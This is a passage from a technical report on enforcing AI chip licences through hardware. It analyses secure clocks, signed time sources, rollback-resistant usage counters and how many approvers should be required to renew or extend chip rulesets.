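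**Lapse to open.** A chip whose restriction lifts at expiry must stay restricted when it loses the time, or the holder could lift the restriction by breaking the clock. That could leave an honest holder restricted for years after the end date. A partial solution, which needs no battery, is to count only the time the chip spends running. If nobody can speed up the oscillator or set the clock forward, this count can't exceed the time that has really passed, so a chip that has counted 90 days since it installed a 90-day ruleset can safely lift the restriction. If it runs 95% of the time, it will do so after about 95 days. Uncounted time undermines a chip that locks at expiry, but it does little harm here because the holder has every reason to keep the clock powered.

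**Lapse to baseline.** The chip should drop to the baseline so that an honest holder can keep using it. As with a fast clock, this helps a dishonest holder only if the baseline has a flaw.

### What flexHEG asks for, and what accelerators have

Petrie and Aarne's lists of requirements for flexHEG include a reliable real-time clock, but don't give a figure for its accuracy or specify where the oscillator should be or what the device should do after losing the time.

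For a chip that locks, a clock that runs within 1% of the true speed would be accurate enough, but the guarantee processor should detect every interruption, however short, and the holder should have no way to set the clock back or reset it. For a chip that lapses to open, the requirement should instead forbid the holder from setting the clock forward, and interruptions could matter much less.

It is unclear whether any current AI accelerator has a secure clock. All of them contain oscillators, and their firmware can presumably measure how long they have been running, but they may not keep time without power or protect their clocks from the holder. The servers around them usually have ordinary battery-backed clocks, which the administrator can set. Petrie and Aarne review several existing components that could take over the guarantee processor's work, including small processors on the accelerator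 and network cards. They compare these components' access to data, security and how easily engineers could adapt them, but not how well the components keep time.

This uncertainty matters most for the quick, firmware-only version of chip licensing, which has to use whatever clock the chip already has. If that clock stops when the power is off, the firmware could still limit a licence to 30 days of operation, but it couldn't make the licence end on 9 February without getting the date from outside the chip.

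## Can trustworthy time be supplied from outside?

A chip whose clock stops when the power goes off has to get the date from an outside source after it restarts. Whatever the source, the message reaches the chip through equipment that the holder controls. A digital signature prevents the holder from forging a date, but the holder can still save old messages and send them later, delay new ones, or pass on only the ones that suit the holder.

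### What an old message can prove

An honest time server wouldn't sign the statement "it is now 1 April 2027" before that day, so anyone can show the signed statement to a chip, on that day or later, to prove that 1 April has come. But a statement signed on 15 January can't prove that April is still in the future, because the holder can keep a copy and present it in June. The same is true of any stored message.

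If a restriction lifts on 1 April, the holder has to show that the date has come. A signed statement of the date does this even if the chip has no clock, though it doesn't show whether the approvers renewed the restriction. If the chip instead locks on 1 April, it has to establish that the date has not yet come, which requires a fresh answer.

One-way sources of time can't provide a fresh answer. Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast the time, but an attacker can record a genuine signal and replay it late. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, the attacker needs only one antenna to do this. Somebody with physical access to the receiver can also unplug its antenna and connect a cheap device that generates a false signal. The holder can likewise store time messages sent through a data diode and feed them in late.

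### Using a nonce to limit the error

To get a fresh answer, the chip generates a nonce, a value that nobody could have predicted, sends it to the time server and starts counting. The server signs the nonce together with its current time, t, and sends both back. When the reply arrives, the chip checks the signature and the nonce, and reads from its own counter that a period r has passed since it sent the nonce.

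The server must have signed after the chip created the nonce, because nobody knew the nonce before then, and it must have signed before the reply arrived. It therefore signed within the last r, so the true time is now between t and t + r.

Over the internet, the round trip r usually takes a fraction of a second. At an air-gapped site, a courier might take two days to carry the nonce out and the reply back. If the server signed at noon on 1 February, the true time when the reply arrives is between noon on 1 February and noon on 3 February, so the chip's clock is wrong by at most two days.

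A chip that locks at expiry should assume the latest possible time, t + r. If it assumed t, the holder could gain ten days of use by delaying the reply for ten days. Assuming t + r removes that gain, and an honest holder loses only the time the nonce took to reach the server. A chip whose restriction lifts at expiry should instead assume t, so that it never lifts the restriction early.

This only works if the chip's counter measures r reasonably accurately. A counter that runs 1% slow would make a two-day wait look about 29 minutes shorter, which hardly matters. A counter that stops when the power is off would be much worse, because the holder could switch the chip off for a month during the exchange and that month would go uncounted. The chip can prevent this by keeping the nonce only in memory that is wiped when the power fails. A reply that arrived after a power cut would then match no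 stored nonce.

Once the chip has the date, its counter can track it. The uncertainty grows by the clock's maximum rate error multiplied by the elapsed time. Over 30 days, a clock accurate to 1% adds at most 7.2 hours. The chip therefore needs a new exchange only after it loses power, and even a firmware-only licence could end on a particular date.

But at an air-gapped site, each restart would leave the chip idle for two days while the courier travelled, unless designers allowed a short grace period once per licence.

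### Time servers on the internet

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which ordinarily doesn't authenticate the server's replies. *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* (Franke, Sibold and colleagues) describes a protected version. The computer first makes an encrypted connection to the server, checks its certificate, and agrees on secret keys with it. The computer then uses these keys to check that each reply came unaltered from the server and matches a particular request, so an attacker can't forge a reply or reuse an old one.

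Network Time Security can't prevent delays, because a delayed message is still genuine. NTP calculates the time as if messages took equally long in both directions, so an attacker who delays only one direction makes the computer get the time wrong. Franke and colleagues show that the error is at most half the round-trip time. By default, NTP rejects round trips longer than a second, which limits the error to half a second.

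A computer that has lost the date also can't tell whether the server's certificate has expired, so someone who had stolen the key for an old certificate could impersonate the server. Franke and colleagues suggest regularly saving the current time and rejecting any certificate that expired before the last saved time. They also warn against falling back to unprotected NTP when the secure connection fails, because an attacker can easily make it fail. A chip's holder could block the secure connection too, so a guarantee processor shouldn't fall back to a weaker source of time.

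Network Time Security still requires the computer to trust the server. If the server lied, the computer couldn't prove it to anyone else, because both hold the same secret keys and the computer could have produced the reply itself. Roughtime, a newer protocol, replaces these shared keys with public signatures. Ladd and Dansarie (2026) describe it in *Roughtime*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards.

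A Roughtime reply contains the time and a margin of error in seconds. To save work, the server combines the fingerprints of many requests into one and signs the result. Each client also receives the fingerprints it needs to check that its request was included. If 100,000 chips asked at once, one signature could answer them all, and each would need 17 extra fingerprints, or 544 bytes.

The client asks at least three servers, run by different parties, one after another. It computes each new nonce partly from the previous server's reply, which proves the order of the replies. Suppose server A answers "10 March" and server B, asked afterwards, answers "1 March". B must have signed later, so at least one of the dates is false. The replies prove a contradiction only when the server asked earlier gives the later date, so the client goes through the list twice.

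Chaining would require only one round trip from an air-gapped site. The courier could carry a single nonce out from the chip, query all the servers from a laptop, and bring back the whole chain for the chip to check.

The client can send the contradictory replies to whoever maintains its list of servers. But the replies don't show which server was wrong, and Ladd and Dansarie leave open who would decide. Their draft suggests that human reviewers could judge cases in an online forum.

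Roughtime is still young. The IESG, which approves the IETF's standards, has accepted it for publication as an experimental protocol. In January 2026, users of its mailing list, *proto-roughtime*, were asking for an up-to-date list of servers. *Taistamp* (2026), a simpler IETF draft, would give small devices a signed time tied to their nonce. It publishes the server's public keys through the domain name system, but a chip would need those keys in its firmware, because its holder could tamper with anything the chip looked up.

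Public randomness beacons, which publish an unpredictable, signed number at regular intervals, can also provide evidence of time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes every minute. Another, called drand, publishes every few seconds, and several independent organisations must cooperate to produce each number. If a chip receives the number scheduled for noon on 1 April, then noon has passed, unless enough operators colluded to produce the number early. A chip could therefore use a beacon to confirm that a restriction's end date has come. But old numbers stay public, so a beacon can't show that a locking chip's licence is still valid.

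| Source of time | Forged messages | Old or delayed messages | Dishonest operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPS | Accepted | Accepted | No check |
| Network Time Security | Rejected | Old replies rejected; error from delay at most half the round trip | No proof of a lie |
| Roughtime | Rejected | Old replies rejected; error from delay limited by the measured wait | Provable if another server contradicts them |
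| Randomness beacon | Rejected | Accepted | Enough operators together can release numbers early |

### Freeze attacks on software updates

Software distributors also have to deal with old messages that carry valid signatures. An attacker who controls a computer's connection can answer every check for updates with an old file that lists no new version. The signature is genuine, so the computer accepts the file and keeps running software with known flaws. The Update Framework (TUF), a set of rules for secure software updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

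TUF puts an expiry date on the signed files that list the current versions. Linux Pro Magazine's *Software updates and TUF* explains that the distributor frequently re-signs a small timestamp file, even when there is nothing new to install. If an attacker keeps supplying an old copy, it soon expires, and under TUF's rules the computer must stop the update with an error. According to an early TUF specification, an attacker in this position can always block updates, but TUF is meant to make sure the failure is noticed.

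Expiring rulesets apply the same idea to AI chips, except that the chip's holder may be the attacker. A user who sees TUF's error will probably try to fix the connection, but a holder who deliberately blocked a stricter ruleset would ignore the error, so the chip has to lock.

TUF also needs a correct clock, because an attacker who can set the computer's clock back can make an expired file look current again. Expiry dates detect old messages only if the chip keeps correct time, so a chip that has lost the correct time still needs a nonce exchange.

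A related trick, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, raises a file's version number so far that the computer rejects every genuine update as too old. A chip that stores the latest date it has seen and rejects earlier ones would have the same weakness. If it accepted one false message dated 2040, it would reject every true date until then. The approvers would need a way to sign a correction, and the chip should accept that correction only in answer to a fresh nonce. Otherwise, the holder could reuse it later to set the clock back.

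### Machines that share the time

A chip that has just restarted could also get the time from a neighbouring chip that kept running. This would avoid the courier's two-day trip. The closest research is on enclaves on Intel's SGX processors.

*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) uses a group of three enclaves that support each other's clocks. Each enclave keeps time with its processor's timestamp counter. When the operating system interrupts an enclave, an attacker could pause it for an unknown period or change the counter, so the enclave stops giving out the time until it gets the time from another enclave in the group. If all three are interrupted at once, they get the time from an outside server. The error is at most the length of the interruption plus the message's round-trip time.

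In a test without attacks, the three clocks' average errors were all below half a millisecond, and the largest single error was 28 milliseconds. During a separate 500-second run, the group contacted the outside server only once. Fernandez and colleagues didn't measure what happened under attack.

For *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne wrote their own version of Triad from its published description because they couldn't get the original code. They then attacked the step in which an enclave works out how fast its counter runs. The enclave asks the outside server to answer some messages at once and others after a second, and compares the counter readings. The messages are encrypted, but an attacker can tell them apart by how long the answers take.

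Bettinger and colleagues made one machine's clock run about 9% slow by delaying only the one-second answers by 100 milliseconds. A 30-day licence would last about 33 days on that clock. When they delayed the immediate answers instead, the clock ran about 11% fast and the error spread to the two honest machines. Triad's enclaves accept another member's time whenever it is later than their own, so they all follow the fastest clock. The honest machines' clocks jumped forward by about 35 milliseconds at first, and kept jumping after later interruptions. The researchers concluded that a single compromised machine could push the other clocks arbitrarily far ahead.

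*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement in which machines check one another's clocks but never set them. Each enclave sets its own clock from the outside server, using measurements over minutes instead of seconds. In a group of 2f + 1 machines, up to f can be malicious. An enclave may give out the time only if its clock agrees with the server's and with those of at least f other members, which must also confirm that they agree with it. Each enclave repeats the check with the other members at least every 1.5 seconds or so, so an attacker can't avoid the checks by leaving the enclave uninterrupted.

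Without attacks, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within a millisecond of the correct time on separate machines. The researchers then tried to slow one of three clocks on a single server. Under Triad, the attacked clock lost 93 milliseconds every second. Under TriHaRd, its total error stayed below 0.13 milliseconds, but it was available only 60% of the time. When they tried to speed up a clock, the other clocks always eventually excluded it.

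These results are encouraging, but they depend on an honest majority. The attacker in TriHaRd controls the operating systems of at most f machines, whereas the owner of a data centre normally controls all of them. For the guarantee to hold, most of the group's machines would have to belong to other parties, perhaps in rival countries. An air-gapped site would need a live connection to use such a group.

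Local checks could probably help guarantee processors more than they help enclaves, because the operating system can't pause guarantee processors or change their clocks. If a holder slowed one crystal with a laser, comparing it with neighbouring clocks would reveal the change. To avoid detection, the holder would have to slow most of the group in the same way. But these comparisons wouldn't help if the holder switched off the whole building, since every clock without a battery would lose the time at once.

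### The power of whoever signs the time

A time server can prolong a licence without holding any of the approvers' keys. If a chip that locks at expiry no longer has a working clock, a server that keeps signing January dates can keep a January licence valid indefinitely. The server can also lock the chip by signing next year's date or by refusing to answer. If a restriction instead lifts at expiry, a statement falsely dated 1 April frees the chip early. Unless the chips require a nonce, the same statement would free every other chip under that restriction.

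Dishonest time servers are a practical concern. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an experiment in which researchers added a few malicious servers to the pool that many NTP users rely on. These servers were enough to disrupt clients across entire countries.

Thieves could misuse an honest server's keys. A Roughtime server signs its replies with a temporary key that is valid only for dates within a set period. Somebody who steals January's key can still sign January dates in June, which the holder of an expired licence could use to make it appear current. To guard against this, Ladd and Dansarie propose consulting several servers.

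The chip could ask several servers for the date and use the middle one. With an odd number of replies, the middle date falls within the range of the honest dates as long as fewer than half the replies are false. But the holder decides which replies reach the chip. If the chip accepts any three replies from five servers, a holder working with two of the servers can deliver their two false dates and only one honest date, so the middle date is false. Requiring all five replies would prevent this, but any one server could then keep the chip from getting a date by not replying.

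| Replies the chip requires | Lying servers it can tolerate | Silent servers it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| One from a single server | 0 | 0 |
| Any three of five | 1 | 2 |
| All five | 2 | 0 |
| Any five of seven | 2 | 2 |

In general, tolerating f servers that give false times takes 2f + 1 replies, and tolerating another s servers that do not reply takes 2f + 1 + s servers in total. This holds only if the servers are independent. Seven servers run by one company, or under one government's legal orders, give little more protection than one.

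The chip can also check replies against its own clock. Thirty days after a good exchange, a chip with a clock accurate to 1% can reject any reply that differs from its own estimate by more than 7.2 hours plus the uncertainty of the exchange. Ladd and Dansarie recommend this kind of limit for NTP. A battery that keeps the clock running therefore greatly reduces the time servers' ability to mislead the chip, since a large error can get through only after the chip has lost its own time. But if the chip always trusts its own estimate over the servers', they can't correct a faulty clock.

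For chips without a reliable clock, setting a false date through the time servers shouldn't be easier than obtaining a renewal. If a renewal needs four of five approvers but two time servers can set a false date, those two servers can keep an old licence running without any approver's consent. Under the middle-date rule, a chip would need to collect at least seven replies to ensure that setting a false date takes at least four false replies.

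A locking chip could avoid this by accepting only renewals that the approvers had signed for its own nonce. If it counted each renewal's lifetime from the moment it sent the nonce, it wouldn't need the calendar date or separate time servers.

This would be a poor arrangement for a restriction that is supposed to end, because approvers could prolong it by refusing to confirm that April had come. An independent beacon would be harder to abuse this way, because it publishes the same number to everyone and the holder needs only one copy.

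## Counting use instead of time, and guarding the count against rollback

A licence can also allow a fixed amount of use instead of expiring on a set date, and the chip stops when it has used that amount. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for instance, propose that a regulator or treaty body set each chip a quota of arithmetic operations.

Counting use instead of time removes one reason to attack the clock. If the holder slows the oscillator that drives the chip, the chip also computes more slowly, so the licence lasts longer but allows no extra work. However, a holder who can restore an earlier count gets the used allowance back.

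### A licence for 10^15 clock cycles

The firmware update in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) uses a counting licence. The licence is a small file signed by the regulator. It contains the number of clock cycles it allows, the device ID of the one chip it is for, and a licence ID that increases with each new licence.

The example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz goes through 1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second, so it would use up the licence in

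10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or about 6.8 days. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is enough for about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 425,000 such licences, however many chips the holder spread it over.

When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence and checks the signature and both IDs. It also checks that the allowance is a sensible number, since a negative one might cause errors in the firmware's arithmetic.

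If no stored licence passes, the chip requests one and will not compute. If a licence passes, the chip records its ID as used, then adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as cycles elapse, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence.

Petrie has the chip record the ID before it fills the meter. If the chip filled the meter first, a holder who could block the recording step would use up the whole allowance and still have an unused licence. With Petrie's order, a power failure between the two steps would only lose the holder a licence.

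The firmware signing key is a second master key, because whoever holds it can replace the regulator's public key inside the firmware. So splitting the licence key among several approvers would achieve little if one manufacturer could still sign new firmware alone.

Petrie counts cycles because every AI chip can do so and most chips probably have several internal clocks to compare. Arithmetic operations are closer to what the approvers want to limit, but harder to count. O'Gara and colleagues list separate meters for floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions, and integer arithmetic. A licence that counted only floating-point operations wouldn't run down while a developer used integers. The H100 already has counters for many kinds of activity, but users can reset ordinary performance counters. Ansari considers these the weakest basis for metering against a hostile holder because they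 were built for debugging.

A holder might also tamper with the wires that feed the meter. Petrie suggests taking several readings and cancelling the rest of the allowance if they differ. Without such a penalty, the holder could keep trying until an attack worked.

A metered chip could slow down gradually as its allowance ran low, instead of stopping completely at zero. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favours continuous control over an on-off switch, arguing that a full shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system.

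### Restoring an old record

The rule that licence IDs must rise works only if the holder can't change the chip's record of used licences. Suppose the record shows that licence 6 was the last one used. The holder copies the memory that stores the record, loads licence 7 and runs the chip until the allowance is gone. The holder then writes the old copy back, so the record shows 6 again and the chip accepts licence 7 a second time. By repeating this, the holder could run the chip indefinitely on one licence.

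To prevent rollback, the chip has to store at least one value that nobody can reset to an earlier state, such as a monotonic counter, or avoid relying on stored values at all. Having the chip sign its record doesn't stop the holder from restoring an old copy, because the signature on that copy is genuine. Encryption doesn't help either, since the holder can restore the copy without reading it.

Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, can hold such a counter if the holder can't write to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest placing ordinary flash inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, so an attacker can't corrupt the memory with voltage spikes. Ideally, only one trusted component could read or write to the flash. Rolling back the count would then be about as hard as breaking into the enclosure, but a firmware update can't add an enclosure to a chip already sold.

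Flash also wears out. If a memory cell survives 100,000 writes, a counter that saved its value every second would wear it out in little more than a day. Saving once an hour would extend this to 11 years, but a holder could then avoid having any use recorded by cutting the power every 59 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues propose a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. The chip could instead round the count up each time it starts, much like adding the full 70 minutes to a TPM's clock. If it added an hour at every start, a holder who cut the power early would lose the unused part of that hour from their allowance.

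### How long the fuses last

Electronic fuses are harder to roll back than flash memory. Each fuse is a tiny link in the chip that a burst of current changes permanently, so restoring an old copy of the memory can't reset it. Chips already use fuses to record the oldest firmware version they will accept, and Petrie suggests using spare fuses to count licences.

Fuses can't count in ordinary binary, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means switching two digits back to 0. The simplest method is to burn one fuse per licence, so 100 fuses can count 100 licences. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, and the H100's public documentation doesn't give a figure.

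| Licence length | Licences a year | How long 100 fuses last | Fuses needed for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 25 years | 20 |
| One month | 12 | 8.3 years | 60 |
| One week | 52 | 1.9 years | 260 |
| One day | 365 | 100 days | 1,825 |

With monthly licences, 100 fuses would probably outlast the chip's useful life, but weekly licences would use them up in under two years. Petrie proposes allowing more use per licence, but the chip could then also run for longer after a renewal is refused.

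Restarts use up fuses too. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the allowance left in its meter, so it has to load a new licence and burn another fuse. A chip with three-month licences that restarts every month burns 12 fuses a year instead of four, and wastes two-thirds of every allowance.

Designers can't save fuses by burning one every three months and keeping the weekly count in ordinary flash. The next fuse would burn only when the holder loaded the first licence of the new quarter, so a holder who kept restoring an old copy of the flash could replay an earlier licence forever and never burn the fuse.

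For chips without secure memory, Petrie proposes that the chip request a new licence each time it starts. The regulator's signed reply allows a set number of operations and is valid only for the nonce in that request, so the chip needs no record of past licences.

If each of 100,000 chips restarted once a month, the regulator would receive about 3,300 requests a day, which an automated service could easily handle. An air-gapped site with a two-day courier trip would lose about 7% of its computing time to monthly restarts.

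### Security blocks that keep no record

In Petrie's 2025 embedded off-switch, each of the chip's thousands of security blocks needs a licence for its own fresh nonce. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence adds a stated amount to the allowance, and each operation the block performs subtracts one. The block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

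None of these steps involves a date. A block in the main design has no permanent memory that can be changed, so the holder has no old record to restore. The public key is built into the circuit, and the allowance is erased when the power goes off.

An old licence would work again only if a block generated the same nonce twice. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, with every block licensed twice a day for five years, and puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from any earlier licence at about 10^-25. Those assumptions give 3.65 × 10^12 licences, a tenth of the total he used, so the chance is closer to 10^-26.

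That calculation assumes the nonces are truly random. A holder who could make the generator repeat nonces, perhaps by disturbing its voltage, could reuse old licences. Petrie therefore proposes combining several sources of randomness and adding some blocks of a different design that don't need random numbers.

Each of these extra blocks builds its nonces from its own ID and a count of the licences it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, which work like fuses except that a high voltage creates a connection instead of breaking one. Petrie allows 2,000 antifuses per block, enough for daily licences over five years. A chip with 1,000 such blocks would need two million antifuses.

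The high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable it. The count would then stop rising, and the last licence would work again. A block could prevent this by checking that the antifuse had changed before adding the allowance.

Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence proves its origin by revealing 50 bits that the block requests. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most half of the bits. Forging a licence by guesswork would then take about 2^25 attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt a second. But every restart requires another licence, so a holder who restarted the chip daily could collect 100 licences in just over three months. The authority would have to limit how many restarts it would cover.

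In all of these designs, a power cut resets every block's allowance to zero. In the main design, it also makes any licence still on its way useless, because the block loses the matching nonce. After a brief outage at a data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks in each, the authority would have to issue 100 million new licences before all the chips could work again. A saboteur who could interrupt the electricity could cause this without touching a chip. Saving the allowances in permanent memory would avoid the problem, but would give the holder a record to roll back.

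### Why a counted licence may never expire

A licence for a fixed amount of use can't end on a fixed date. Suppose an authority issues one licence of 10^15 cycles a week to each of 100,000 chips, and the holder runs the chips only half the time. After a year, the holder has about 26 unused licences per chip, enough to run every chip at full speed for 177 days. If the authority then bans training runs of 10^26 operations and stops issuing licences, the holder still has enough for six such runs, and could use those licences even three years later.

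The chip accepts a licence only if its ID is higher than the last one loaded, so loading a licence with a higher ID would cancel all the earlier ones. But someone with a stockpile of licences has no reason to load it.

Stockpiling also undermines forced updates. A licence issued in March 2027 can't require a ruleset version that doesn't exist until 2028, so a holder with stockpiled licences could keep using a ruleset with a known flaw, unless that ruleset had its own end date and the chip had a clock to enforce it.

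Embedded off-switches prevent the holder from hoarding licence files, because each licence works only with a nonce that its block has just generated. But the holder can hoard allowance inside the chip. A block subtracts from its allowance only when it does some work, so a chip that is switched on but idle keeps what it has. The holder could also keep loading new licences into it, since each one adds to the total. If an idle chip draws 100 watts and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, keeping its allowance for a year costs about $70, a tiny fraction of an accelerator's price. A power failure would erase the stored allowance, but a data centre can have backup power.

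Counting use also works poorly for a restriction meant to lift on a certain date. At 1.7 gigahertz, 90 days is about 1.3 × 10^16 clock cycles. A chip running at 2 gigahertz would reach that number in 77 days, while one that stayed in a warehouse would remain restricted indefinitely. If the chip counted arithmetic operations instead, its holder could end the restriction sooner by running pointless calculations.

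### Making holders account for their licences

To limit stockpiling, Petrie proposes making holders show that they have used their old licences before they get new ones. Each chip would use remote attestation to report the last licence it had loaded. If the authority sent licence 8 only after the chip had reported loading licence 7, the holder would never have more than one spare.

After a refusal, the holder would have at most 13.6 days of use left, from the licence in the meter and the spare. With 100,000 chips, that is enough for less than half of a run of 10^26 operations. The reports limit how much the holder can save, but the spare licence could still go unused for years. Petrie would also like each chip to store several licences so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt its work, and each extra licence adds 6.8 days.

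The embedded off-switch would need reports of the remaining allowance instead, so that the authority could refuse to top up idle chips. It would be simpler for each licence to reset the allowance to a fixed maximum rather than add to it. Either way, air-gapped sites would have to send out more data, and their security officers might object to the reports as they might to nonces.

Designers could get much closer to a real end date by preventing the holder from saving unused time for later. Suppose a licence is issued in response to a fresh nonce and allows seven days of powered-on time, counted from when the chip sent the nonce. The timer runs even when the chip is idle, and a power cut wipes both the timer and the nonce. The licence therefore lasts at most seven days and ends immediately if the holder switches the chip off, even though the chip has no battery and never receives the date.

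Petrie's firmware design comes close to this, because its cycle meter can run while the chip is idle and loses its contents when the power goes off. It falls short because licence files can be stored and the chip's speed can vary. If an idle chip slowed to a fifth of its normal speed, 6.8 days of allowance would last 34 days. A separate timer running at a constant rate would solve the speed problem, but it would need protection from a holder who tried to slow it.

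| | Calendar time | Powered-on time | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the licence run down while the chip is off? | Yes | No, but the design can cancel it at power-off | No, but the design can cancel it at power-off |
| Does it run down while the chip is on but idle? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What does the holder gain by slowing the oscillator? | Extra days of use | Extra days of use, if the timer has its own oscillator | No extra work |
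| What does the chip need? | A clock that runs without main power, or the date from outside after each restart | A timer, plus protected memory or a fresh licence at each start | A secure meter, plus protected memory or a fresh licence at each start |
| Can it guarantee that a permission ends by a certain date? | Yes | Yes, if power-off cancels the licence and the holder can't store spares | No |

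O'Gara and colleagues treat a real-time clock as the remedy for stockpiling, because a licence could then include a date after which the chip won't activate it. The licence in *Resourced Authority* has a budget, a start date and an expiry date, so the holder can't use the budget early or save it for later. If an attacker froze the clock, the chip would still stop when the budget ran out, as long as the holder couldn't also roll back the count.

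## Who gains power when renewal is required?

A chip eventually needs another signature whether its licence runs out by date or by use, and anyone who can withhold that signature has power over the chip's holder. If a renewal requires approval from k of n approvers, any n − k + 1 of them can block it.

| Signatures needed from five approvers (k) | Refusals that block renewal (n − k + 1) | Chance of failure if each approver misses one renewal in 20 |
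|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | less than 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% |

The last column assumes that each approver's chance of failing to sign is independent of the others'. A high k protects chip holders from rules that only a few governments want, but an accidental failure is ten times as likely when all five signatures are required as when four are.

What a refusal achieves depends on what the chips do at expiry.

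| Type of rule | What n − k + 1 approvers can do by refusing to sign | What k approvers can do by signing |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse to locked | Stop every chip | Keep the chips running under rules they choose |
| Lapse to open | Free every chip | Keep the restriction going on chips that load the renewal |
| Lapse to baseline | Drop every chip to its limited uses | Keep the wider permissions going |
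| Permanent | Keep the restriction by blocking its repeal | Change or lift the restriction |

An end date changes the effect of a refusal, but blocking takes the same number of approvers in all four cases.

### An approver that has freed its own chips

*International Security Applications*, Part III of the flexHEG study (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), starts from a scheme in which every approver must sign each new ruleset. If the approvers can't agree on the next one and there is no other way to renew, all the chips lock. Any approver could threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions. Aarne and Petrie think this threat is most dangerous from an approver that has secretly broken the restrictions on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down its rivals' data centres while its own kept running.

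An approver that refuses renewal would also shut down its own chips, unless it has broken their locks, but some approvers may lose far more than others. Suppose three approvers hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the restricted chips. The smallest holder can stop the other 90% by giving up its own 10%. This makes its threat to refuse more credible than the largest holder's, especially if it has unrestricted chips in reserve. Its rivals could retaliate through trade or diplomacy. They could also start making chips without guarantee processors, but new production would take much longer than a 90-day ruleset lasts.

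### Letting a majority extend the old rules

Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current ruleset even when they can't all agree on a new one. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could keep the chips running, so no single approver could force concessions from the others by threatening to block an extension.

Two approvers could still pressure the third by refusing to extend the ruleset until it met their demands. Their own chips might not have to stop, because two signatures make a valid extension. They could sign one privately, load it in their own data centres and keep the file from the third approver. If a single copy leaked, the third approver could use it to restart its chips. Withholding an extension would also be harder if chips accepted only those recorded in a public log.

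If one signature were enough, the third approver could sign its own extension. But any approver could then agree to a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.

If an extension takes signatures from e of n approvers, any e of them can secretly prolong the old rules, and any n − e + 1 can block an extension. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so changing the threshold to make one abuse harder makes the other easier.

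| Signatures needed from three approvers to extend | Who can lock every chip by refusing | Who can secretly prolong the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Nobody, since all three would know |

Adding approvers makes both abuses harder. If three of five approvers must sign, each abuse takes three conspirators. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a larger group agrees more slowly. It is also more likely to include a government with a high tolerance for risk, which could veto any stricter ruleset.

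Easy extensions also weaken the end date. If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver that likes the old ruleset can veto every replacement and extend the old one for years, making it nearly permanent despite its end date.

Some gap between the two thresholds is useful, however. *Resourced Authority* includes a similar gap in its scheme for governing AI agents, which need a larger margin of support to start running than to continue. This keeps the decision from flipping repeatedly when support is close to the threshold. Petrie and Aarne would also vary the threshold with the size of the change. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range would take fewer signatures. For example, four of five approvers might set a range of 10^25 to 10^26 operations for the training limit, and any three could then move the limit within that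 range.

### Catching an approver that signs twice

Remote attestation won't reveal a secret extension if the approver claims to have lost the chips that received it. Aarne and Petrie's only remaining safeguard is a guarantee processor that holds the approver's key and numbers everything it signs.

Computer scientists use "equivocation" to mean sending conflicting statements to different recipients. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), a paper on systems that must keep working when some members cheat, distinguishes detecting equivocation from preventing it. Detection requires proof that both statements were sent, so a cheater will try to hide one.

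Serial numbers can reveal that a hidden message exists. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) describes TrInc, a trusted counter that never attaches the same number to two messages. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) explains that if a device sends conflicting messages to different recipients, each recipient sees a gap in the numbers. Suppose an approver's device signs the stricter ruleset as number 41, a secret extension of the old ruleset as 42, and the next public renewal as 43. The other approvers see 41 and 43 but not 42, so they can demand an explanation.

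They would notice that number 42 was missing only when number 43 appeared, perhaps three months later. The approver might also say that number 42 was a harmless test. To rule out this excuse, the agreement could require every approver to publish everything its device signs and treat any missing number as a breach.

Preventing secret extensions altogether would be better. One simple rule would forbid the signing device from extending any version older than the newest it has signed. But the approver could get around this by secretly extending version 4 before publicly signing version 5. Limiting how far into the future an extension can reach would at least reduce how long the secret extension is useful.

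Backup keys would undermine this protection. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, since destroying every key that can issue licences would permanently disable the chips. But a backup in a second device would have its own counter. The approver could use it to sign a secret message numbered 42 while the main device signed a public message with the same number, so there would be no gap in the public messages' numbering.

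An approver that has no backup of its signing key could lose its vote in a fire. Under k-of-n approval, the others could sign an update that replaced the lost key, as long as k of them remained. If new rulesets require every approver's signature, a single lost key would prevent any change, including its own replacement. Unanimous approval therefore needs either backups or a separate procedure for replacing keys, and someone could abuse either one.

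### The argument for keeping the veto

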